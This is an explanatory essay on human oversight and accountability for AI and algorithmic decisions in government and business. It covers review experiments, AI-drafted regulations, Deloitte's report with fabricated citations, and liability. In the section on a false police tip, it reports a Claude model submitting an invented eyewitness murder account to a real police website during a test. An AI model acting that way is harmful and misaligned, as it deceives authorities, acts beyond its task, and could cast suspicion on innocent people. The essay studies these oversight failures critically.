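Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise more of their control in advance, by giving the agent rules, constraints and values, and by specifying when it should hand a case to a human. In the benefits office, one rule could be that the agent may never close a claim without an official's agreement. Afterwards, people inspect what the agent did and revise its instructions. The person in charge remains morally answerable for the result even when not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions.

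The researchers think this kind of oversight is arguably in line with Article 14. It would not count on its own as meaningful involvement in the UK, because the ICO doesn't accept design work done long before the decision. However, if a human sets a simple, very precise rule and the software merely applies it, the ICO regards the decision as the human's. A rule that closes a claim after 28 days without a reply might qualify, but one that needs the software to judge whether someone's proof of income is complete would not. An instruction that hands the case to an official before the claim closes would satisfy both laws more easily, if the official then looks into it.

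### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, questioned the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from various governments. Some restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others required that officials keep their discretion or that human oversight be meaningful. In his view, they all relied on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which research shows people do poorly.

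Green argued that policies requiring human oversight can be worse than useless, because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to abandon an unreliable tool can adopt it by arguing that an official will catch the mistakes. When the official misses them, the blame falls on the official rather than on the agency's leaders or the supplier, even though the official didn't choose the tool and had no realistic chance of correcting it.

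A survey of policies can show what governments assume, but not whether any government adopted a system it would otherwise have rejected. The argument is still plausible. Utah, for example, defended its prescribing pilot by pointing to the doctors' reviews, even though it planned to end those reviews.

The SCHUFA judgment and the UK's test answer part of the objection, since adding a token reviewer no longer exempts a decision from the rules. However, a British agency that fails the test can usually keep using the system if it provides the safeguards. The law lets claimants contest bad decisions but doesn't require the agency to show that the system is good enough to use.

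Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

Suppose a trial of the fraud software flags 1,000 claims for suspension, 100 of them wrongly, and officials reviewing the flags catch 30 of those mistakes. A policy that only requires a human reviewer might allow the agency to proceed. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to disclose that 70 people would wrongly lose their payments despite the review, and explain why that was acceptable. It might justify this by showing that officials working without the software wrongly suspend 120 people for every 1,000 suspensions. Or it might use the flags only to ask claimants for more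 documents.

That comparison is necessary for the proposal to be fair. If an agency has to justify only its new systems, it may keep a worse method simply because it is old. The agency would also have to repeat the trial and seek approval again after major software changes.

Public review can also fail. Legislators can approve a long technical justification without reading it, just as an official can approve a draft. Or they may understand it and still accept a harsh system because the people it harms have few votes. Publishing error rates for different groups might have exposed the Dutch tax authority's scoring system in time, but only if reviewers had asked for the rates and objected to them.

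Under the proposal, someone would still have to look at individual cases. Even a well-justified system would wrongly suspend payments to some people, and each of them would need an official with the file, the time and the authority to reverse the decision. The agency's justification would make it harder to blame these officials for all the errors, because the agency's leaders would have stated in advance how many they expected the officials to miss.

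## Policy papers and regulations drafted with AI

An official who suspends someone's housing benefit applies a policy that other people wrote, often after reading reports by consultants or civil servants. An error in the policy or the reports can affect everyone the policy covers. AI can now draft these documents too, and the person who adopts a policy may have had little to do with its contents.

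A draft becomes policy only when a minister or official with the legal power to do so adopts it. Ministers have always adopted papers they didn't write, so a policy isn't invalid merely because AI drafted it. But whoever adopted it has to defend the reasons and evidence behind it, which critics can challenge in parliament, in the press and often in court.

### What a US agency has to explain

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency normally publishes a proposed regulation, invites public comments, and issues the final rule with an explanation called a preamble. It keeps a record of the studies, comments and other material it considered. The agency doesn't have to reply to every comment, but courts expect it to answer the significant ones, meaning those that raise points that could change the rule.

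A person or company harmed by the rule can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The court considers the reasons the agency gave at the time, and won't accept better ones that the agency's lawyers think of later. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency within the Department of Transportation had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected most manufacturers to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that even if the belts were useless, the agency should have considered requiring airbags.

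Courts are reluctant to examine who did the thinking behind a regulation. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had studied the record behind an order. Someone who challenges an AI-drafted rule may therefore struggle to find out whether the official who signed it had read it, though gaps in the written explanation are easier to attack.

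### The Department of Transportation's plan

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that more than 100 employees of the U.S. Department of Transportation had attended a demonstration of Gemini, Google's AI model, the month before. The department writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations, and staff would do the rest. Another concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product".

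The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens the process. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes, and he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

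One employee recalled that the presenter also dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". Some of it is standard wording that software could safely write, but the preamble is also where the agency gives its reasons and answers comments, so it is the part that matters most in court.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argued that language models would make the decisions under this plan, not just support them. The demonstration suggests the same, since a person who supplies only keywords hasn't chosen the regulatory approach, the alternatives or the evidence. However, staff could settle all of these first and give Gemini a detailed outline to write up, in which case the reasons would be their own even if Gemini wrote 90 percent of the words.

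Either way, staff would need enough expertise to catch mistakes. ProPublica reported that the department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

According to one employee, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. By August it was also using agentic AI to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a similar tool to judge whether commenters supported a proposal. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations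 to repeal and draft the documents (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking (Skerry, *AI Regs Don't Believe the Hype*, 2026).

Sentiment is a poor guide to which comments matter, because rulemaking isn't a vote. Suppose a proposed rule on train brakes attracts 20,000 comments. One engineer supports the rule but points out that the agency tested the brakes only on dry rails. If software files this comment under "support" and nobody reads it, the agency may fail to answer a point that could change the rule, and a court could send the rule back. The same software could help by grouping identical form letters, leaving staff more time for unusual comments.

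Hans van Oostrom, an AI specialist at the University of Florida quoted by SEJ, objected that people generally can't understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This is a stronger objection to using AI to sort comments than to using it for drafting. A court can compare a preamble's reasons with the evidence, whoever wrote them, but an agency that relied on software to decide which comments to read may be unable to explain why it ignored one.

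### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates welfare penalties, such as pausing unemployment payments. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Within weeks, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found multiple errors in it, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an *Australian Financial Review* article.

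Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist and a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. A journalist's enquiry, reproduced in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, pointed out that Deloitte had used the article to justify design principles for the system, although Carney argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

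Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. With the employment department's consent, the consultants used tools based on ChatGPT to help analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, they used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

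The employment department replied that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, and noted that the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587. The Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that this was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract.

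| | Part in the error | How they answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| The consultants | Used AI to complete the citations and missed some of its mistakes | To Deloitte, under its internal policies |
| Deloitte | Delivered the report as its own expert advice | Corrected the report, repaid the instalment and apologised |
| The department | Accepted and published the report | Had to explain the errors publicly and replace the report |

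In its apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm's chief executive signed the apology, rather than the consultants who had run the citations through AI. After the first corrected version, the department published another on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

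Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done a core part of the analysis. On Deloitte's account, this was AI-assisted work, in which the consultants planned the review and used AI for particular tasks. The false footnotes don't prove that its findings were wrong, but the firm had failed to catch errors that anyone with a library catalogue could find. That is a reason to worry about its checks on the code analysis, which outsiders can't repeat without access to the code.

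In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, revealed fake citations in a Deloitte report on health workers, for which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid C$1.6 million. The original 2023 contract did not mention AI, The Canadian Press found. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the government changed its contracting templates ten days after the revelation. Bidders must now state whether and how they intend to use AI.

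Australia also changed its terms for consultants. Under the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), an agency must either prohibit AI or approve specific uses. If it approves any, the supplier must list the AI systems and the purpose and extent of their use, check the outputs, and keep detailed records. The supplier remains "fully responsible" for the contract whatever AI it uses. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminds agencies that banning AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

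If these terms had been in place, using an unlisted AI tool for the citations would have clearly breached the contract. Without them, the employment department had to argue that the report fell short of professional standards. Even with the terms, someone would still have had to look up the invented books to discover that they didn't exist.

### Errors that a final check usually misses

A final check works best on mistakes that are visible on the page. A reviewer can find out in a minute that a cited book doesn't exist, as lawyers who cited invented court cases have learned. Checking Carney's article takes longer, because the reviewer has to read it to see that it doesn't support the claim. If the report omits an important study, there is no footnote to check, and only someone who knows the field or repeats the search is likely to notice.

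An option that nobody considered is even harder to find. Suppose an environment ministry asks an AI agent for a paper on how often factories should test their wastewater. The agent compares monthly, quarterly and annual tests, with accurate costs and real references, and the minister chooses quarterly tests. The paper leaves out the option of requiring tests when the river is low and pollution does the most harm. A reviewer could verify every sentence without thinking of this option.

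An official who researched the paper would probably have spoken to river inspectors, and one of them might have mentioned the low water in August. That official could still have forgotten to ask, or dropped the idea because the industry disliked it. An AI system might suggest more options than a tired civil servant would. But even when every sentence in the paper is true, it matters whether the official worked through the alternatives. An official who did can explain to a parliamentary committee why the policy ignores river levels, while one who only approved the agent's paper may first hear of the idea at the hearing.

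In American rulemaking, public comments are a second chance to catch an omission. This safeguard is weaker if AI also sorts the comments and drafts the replies. A consultant's report normally has no comment period. Officials can guard against omissions by writing down their own options before they see the AI's draft, then using the draft to add to the list.

### How a reader could tell who did the work

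False citations don't show whether a person wrote a document with AI help or an AI wrote it under human supervision. In Deloitte's case they came from a formatting task at the end, while an agent could write an entire policy paper with flawless references. Correcting the citations also removes a clue that AI was used.

A disclosure statement is more useful if it is specific. "We used AI in preparing this report" could describe a spelling check or the whole analysis. In its letter listing the corrections to its report, Deloitte said the methodology section now recorded the code analysis, but mentioned no similar disclosure about the citations. A reader of that section could therefore learn about the AI use the client had approved but not the use that had caused the errors.

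The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have tried to separate AI assistance from sign-off. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make that certification. It also requires the person submitting the code to review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it.

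An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation also asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. In July 2026 a patch in *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner objected that naming models gave their makers "free advertising" and added little useful information. By early November the kernel's page on AI assistants no longer had a section on this label, but the ban on AI sign-offs remained.

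The label's more basic limitation was that contributors would have used it both for a function they had planned themselves and for a change that an agent had designed overnight. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should include their prompts if a short set of them produced most of the code. A prompt that specifies each step shows that the person chose the method, whereas "find and fix a bug in this driver" leaves the method to the AI. Contributors must also understand their entire submission and be ready to answer reviewers' questions, much as California expects of an engineer in responsible charge.

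Logs can add detail, but they mostly record events. In their August 2026 study of AI coding tools, Farrag and Saber traced responsibility through nine stages of software work, from assigning a task to deploying the code. At each stage, they tried to identify who could act, who did, who had to check, who bore the consequences and what record remained.

A study of companies' documentation and contracts found that the coding tool Cursor offers a feature that can approve low-risk changes by itself, and the platform records the result as an approval. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, requires a person to click a button before certain automatic checks run on an agent's work, but the person can click it without reading the code. Tools also differ in whose name appears on the work. GitHub's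 own agent appears as the author of its changes, with the person as co-author, while Anthropic's Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the person's account with a label in the text. These documents can't show how carefully users check the work in practice.

A government department could keep a similar record for a policy paper, naming who framed the question, listed the options, searched for evidence, wrote the draft, checked it against the sources and adopted it. If an AI agent did everything except frame the question and adopt the paper, the paper is supervised AI work, even if an official edited every page. An official's dated notes on the options, written before the first draft, would be better evidence of human judgement than an approval at the end.

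The department might not control all of these records. Even a tool that government staff develop may run on a private company's model. SweetREX, which the US housing department and the consumer finance regulator have used, relies on Google's AI models. According to an article on the Notice & Comment blog, government purchases of AI systems often lack robust transparency audits, while rulemaking depends on openness. An agency that wants to show how it reached a rule would have to secure access to the tool's logs in the contract before anyone challenges the rule.

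## How well people check work done by AI

Logs and dated notes can show that a person reviewed an AI agent's work, but not whether the review would have caught a mistake. Researchers test how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in documents or advice and counting how many the reviewers find. The results are discouraging, although few experiments so far have involved agents doing real work.

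### An AI tool, an AI employee and a human employee

Some companies now list AI agents on their organisation charts, with names and job titles. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, and three researchers from the Boston Consulting Group tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's output. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that 31 percent said their organisation described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 percent said it listed agents on an organisation chart.

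In January 2026 the researchers gave these managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. Everyone in a field saw the same drafts, but the researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The team had registered this design in advance in a public entry, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. According to the entry, the researchers also varied the order of the documents and balanced the three groups by field, how often the managers reviewed other people's work and how often they used AI.

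The final analysis covered 813 managers. Across all of them, the label made no statistically significant difference to how many errors they caught.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary with the same main title as the paper, gives the figures from a recent version of the paper. In this subgroup, managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts caught 17 percent fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had, or about 10 errors for every 12. The "AI employee" label also raised requests for a further review by 22 percentage points, from a baseline of 50 percent. Managers given that label assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability for the documents to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

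The subgroup was small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers came from such organisations, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Heil also notes that some of the estimates are noisy and that this split was not the primary one the researchers had pre-registered. Pre-registration commits researchers to particular comparisons before they see the data, which keeps them from searching through many subgroups until one shows an effect by chance. The public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts, but the detailed analysis plan is not public.

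Other accounts of the study put the drop in errors caught at 16 or 18 percent, a minor difference. More seriously, BCG's online summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, attributes the 18 percent to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning the subgroup. A reader would think that the label affects managers in general, but the full sample showed no such effect.

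The researchers assigned the labels at random, but not the organisation charts. Companies that put agents on their charts may differ in other ways, such as being more enthusiastic about AI, so the experiment can't show that the chart itself makes managers careless.

In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggested that managers don't see an AI employee's mistakes as their own problem, because they can blame the technology team or the executives who wanted AI employees. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and eventually believing that Steve had made the mistake. One manager told the researchers that when something went wrong, colleagues asked why an agent named Kevin had made a mistake.

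The results for the human employee give this explanation some support. Managers checked more of Alex's work themselves and asked for less additional review, so delegation alone doesn't seem to make people pass the checking on to others.

Asking for a second review can be responsible when a reviewer is unsure. The experiment did not follow the documents past the first review, so it did not show whether a second reviewer would have caught the errors the first one missed. Krass reports that 98 percent of the comparison group wanted another review when it was free, but only 45 percent did when they had to pay for it. In an office where second reviews are free, the second reviewer could receive nearly everything and might assume that the first had already checked it.

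Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is held responsible for its mistakes. This would remove the excuse that Kevin did it. It would not have helped the permit officer, whose name was already on every decision but who lacked both the time and the information to question the drafts.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Medical experiments measure automation bias more directly, because the researchers can decide when the AI's advice is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. The researchers chose a rating for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

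The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Expertise reduced the bias toward following the suggestion but did not remove it, though some of the gap between correct and wrong suggestions may come from differences between the images.

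Training doesn't seem to stop people from following wrong advice from AI either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult ChatGPT recommendations with no deliberate errors, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. All the doctors could ignore the advice and use their ordinary sources. The first group scored about 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 percent.

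These experiments show that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that a particular piece of AI advice was sound, although approval is supposed to provide that evidence. They don't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it. A doctor who follows a system that is nearly always right may make fewer mistakes overall than one who works alone. The researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make, and doctors who see a wrong suggestion once a month would have less reason to be on guard.

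### Why checking gets harder with practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less its operator practises the work and keeps track of what is happening, so the operator is less prepared to step in when needed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, its user stops paying close attention to the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. Users then take shortcuts. Even experienced programmers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed automated tests.

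The article is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence about agents is users' accounts of their own experience. The evidence on older automation is stronger, but monitoring a control room is a different job from approving a memo. The general mechanism is still plausible for office work. An official who hasn't decided a case from scratch for two years will find it harder to notice what an agent's draft has left out.

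Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important points and to design screens that help people regain their understanding of the work. They say employers should rotate staff, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue. In the permit office, officers might decide one day's cases each month without the agent. That would slow the office down, but the officers would keep some of the knowledge that makes their approval meaningful.

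Inattention can also be a sensible response to the job. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, found that people who oversee AI can be harder and more expensive to motivate when the AI is more reliable.

Suppose, for example, that an employer pays a bonus for each error a reviewer finds, and a reviewer needs at least £2 to make a careful check worth the effort. If one draft in 50 is wrong, the reviewer has to check 50 drafts on average to find an error, so the bonus must be at least £100. If a better agent gets only one draft in 1,000 wrong, the bonus must rise to £2,000. If the employer leaves it at £100, even a reviewer with no bias towards machines will skim.

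*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of workers who weigh what they stand to gain and lose. In the model, very small differences in workers' ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour. Those who verify well become more valuable to their employer, while some others rationally delegate too much and check too little. The modelled workers have no psychological bias, so warning them about automation bias would not change what they do.

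Planted errors can restore the incentive. If the employer in the example adds a known error to one draft in 50, the £100 bonus works again, as long as reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. The employer also learns what share of errors each reviewer catches. But the employer has to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before the drafts take effect, and reviewers spend time on problems the employer created.

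### How volume affects checking

The following figures for the permit office are hypothetical. Suppose an officer spends six hours a day reviewing drafts, 3 percent of the drafts contain a serious error, and the officer catches 40 percent of those errors.

| | 200 drafts a day | 2,000 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each draft | 108 seconds | About 11 seconds |
| Drafts with a serious error | 6 | 60 |
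| Errors that pass if the officer catches 40 percent | 3.6 | 36 |
| Errors that pass if the officer catches 10 percent | 5.4 | 54 |

The third row overstates how many errors the busier office would catch, since an officer with 11 seconds per draft is unlikely to catch the same share as one with 108. The last row is probably closer for 2,000 drafts. In that row, a tenfold rise in volume brings a fifteenfold rise in undetected errors, from 3.6 to 54.

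Hiring more officers would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. Spending 15 minutes on each of 2,000 drafts would take 500 hours, or about 83 officers working six hours each, and an office that could afford that many officers might not have bought the agent.

The office could save time by checking only some drafts properly. In six hours, an officer could spend 15 minutes on each of 24 drafts and let the other 176 through. If the office picks the 24 at random from a day's 200, they will contain 0.7 errors on average. Even an officer who catches every error in those files would then let 5.3 through, compared with 3.6 when skimming all 200. To do better than skimming, the office has to choose files that contain more than 40 percent of the errors, so the chosen files must be over three times as likely as an average file to be wrong. Files from large factories and first-time applicants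 might be, but the office would have to test this rather than trust the agent's estimate of which files are difficult.

People can approve software's decisions with almost no review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it and sent the mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off on the denials in batches without opening any patient's file.

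Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. Matching codes is much simpler than judging a permit application, and it may not need a doctor at all. But a patient could still receive a bill because of a denial issued under the name of a doctor who had formed no view of the case.

Since January 2025, California law has barred insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional has to make that decision and consider the patient's own circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for this review, so a regulator would have to infer from the insurer's records whether anyone had really considered the patient.

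### A false tip to the police

Nobody was checking each of the AI's actions in a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. On 18 July, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, who use it to collect information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model sent in an invented eyewitness account.

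CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, which was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did not mislead an investigation. A more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person long before Anthropic noticed.

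The error was obvious enough that almost any approver would have stopped the message, which told the police about a murder the sender had not seen. By contrast, an officer could look straight at the draft in the permit file and miss the problem with the winter samples. More attentive reviewers would not have helped in Philadelphia, because the test had no reviewer at the point of submission. An off-switch wouldn't have helped either, because people have to know about a problem before they can use one.

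Late detection also lets errors accumulate. If the permit office missed 3.6 errors each working day and found out after 81 days, it would have about 200 wrong decisions to reopen, and some of the factories would already have built their discharge pipes.

The people who designed Anthropic's test had more control over the outcome than anyone watching it would have had. They could have prevented the false tip without a reviewer by running the test on copies of web pages or by blocking the model from submitting forms. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

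### Control and the feeling of responsibility

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel when an AI system narrows their choices. They analysed data from 274 online participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten videos in which the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

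Participants with a single option chose more accurately and faster than the others, which is unsurprising because the one action left in the first nine rounds was always correct. Reducing six options to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants with one option could reject it, but did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions.

In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, overseers with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. All groups held the system's developer about equally responsible, so the overseers who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer.

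The participants had no training with drones, and nothing real was at stake. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. Faas and colleagues point out that philosophers usually consider someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if the person's actions contributed to it and the person understood the situation well enough. By that standard, the participants with one option were right to feel less responsible.

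The managers in Wiles's experiment had less excuse, because those with an "AI employee" had the same documents, time and power to correct errors as those with an "AI tool". Only the label differed, yet in the subgroup, managers with an "AI employee" assigned themselves less of the responsibility. A reviewer who says "that wasn't really my decision" may therefore have lacked control, or may only be influenced by how the AI was labelled. To tell which, an inquiry would have to look at what the reviewer could see and change.

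Faas and colleagues also warn designers against "pseudo-choices", options that exist only to make the overseer feel involved. Approve and reject buttons offer only a pseudo-choice if the officer has no time to look for grounds to reject. In the experiment, accuracy improved only when the human had no meaningful choice left. If the only aim is to pick the safest action, the system might as well act alone, with its developer or operator answering for the result.

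### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, and their actions made the accident worse. Early accounts stressed operator error, though the operators had acted on what the control panel showed them.

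The criminal case against Uber's safety driver partly fits the pattern, and Green makes a version of the same argument against human oversight of government algorithms. The last round of the drone experiment fits it more closely. A record of that round would show that an alert participant chose an action and the drone then crashed. An investigator who had only the record might blame the participant, even though none of the actions on the screen could have prevented the crash.

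The argument is most convincing when the person could neither find the error nor change the conditions of the work, as with the officer who had 108 seconds for each draft. Disciplining the officer might satisfy the people downstream, but the next officer would make the same mistake.

The argument that a human reviewer is a "crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, is weaker when the person had real control and did not use it. Uber's safety driver could have watched the road. A doctor who signs a batch of insurance denials could open a few files, and has a professional licence that gives some independence from the employer. An insurer that expects doctors to sign that quickly shares the blame and probably bears most of it, but the doctor still chose to sign. Calling every reviewer a crumple zone would also give reviewers a reason not to try, since nobody could fault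 them for anything they missed.

### Answering for limits set in advance

Even if the nearest human often can't fairly take the blame, Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's limits remains answerable for the result, because that person had the chance to take precautions.

The main example is a research leader whose agent handles professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. To stop it from telling a journalist about unpublished results, the leader can specify at the start which subjects are confidential and which correspondents the agent must refer to a person.

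A human secretary might not need such detailed instructions. A new employee would learn from a year in the group that the leader never discusses unpublished work with journalists, and the leader could ask whether the employee understood why. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method works reliably with an AI agent, so the leader has to spell out commitments that people usually pick up from coworkers.

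They call the resulting responsibility "strict moral answerability", and the research leader has it even if the precautions were reasonable. In Bovens's terms, this covers the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. Penalising the leader is a separate matter, and would usually be unfair if the leader had taken every sensible precaution.

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to a different place where responsibility lies. In the permit office, they might work out like this:

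| Failure | Example | Who would have to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody told the agent that samples must cover every season | The managers who approved its instructions |
| Translation | The managers set the rule, but the technical staff configured the agent to check only the number of samples | The technical staff and whoever tested their work |
| Compliance | The agent received a clear rule and granted the permit anyway | The supplier, and the managers who relied on the agent to follow the rule |
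| Inspection | Nobody compared a sample of granted permits with the files afterwards | The managers responsible for auditing the agent |

The approving officer does not appear in the last column, but would still have to explain failing to act on a problem visible in the draft, such as a reason that contradicted itself. The more serious questions concern decisions other people made before the officer saw the draft.

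This approach fits the Philadelphia case well. The people who set up the test could have kept the model away from real forms, and they could have foreseen that something might go wrong on a stranger's website. They owe an explanation even if none of them could have predicted a false murder tip.

It is harder to apply when the person who sets the limits knows little about the agent. A small shopkeeper may write two sentences of instructions for a product whose weaknesses only the supplier understands. The shopkeeper could have taken precautions, but mostly in theory. Holding only the shopkeeper answerable would make them another crumple zone, one step further from the accident. The supplier had a much better opportunity earlier, when it could have tested the product and warned its customers.

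Luck is another difficulty. Two offices might give their agents the same incomplete instructions, but only one might receive an application with misleading winter samples and end up with a polluted river. It seems fair for that office to owe the fishery an answer that the other doesn't, but unfair to judge its managers as more careless. An inspector who wanted to improve the instructions would have equal reason to visit both offices.

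Written limits can also create an illusion of control, as Baum and colleagues recognise. A manager with 40 pages of rules for an agent may feel safe without knowing whether the agent follows them. The office can test these rules the same way it tests a human reviewer, by planting a case that breaks one and seeing whether anyone or anything stops it.

The two arguments mostly concern different people. The crumple zone argument is a defense for an approver who receives finished work under conditions someone else set, and the argument from advance limits is a way to identify who set them. The arguments conflict when one person holds both roles. An officer who helped write the agent's instructions and then agreed to review 2,000 drafts a day can fairly say that no one could have caught the error in 11 seconds, but has to explain why one reviewer seemed enough.

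## Who is liable when AI work causes harm

A manager who set an AI agent's limits may owe an injured person an explanation without owing them any money. Private law, which governs claims between people and companies, decides whether anyone has to pay. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics that the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published a legal statement on how English private law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones from the same group, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

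The taskforce concluded that existing law can handle most of these cases. It did not consider AI use by public authorities, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so its conclusions cover a private business but don't directly cover the permit office.

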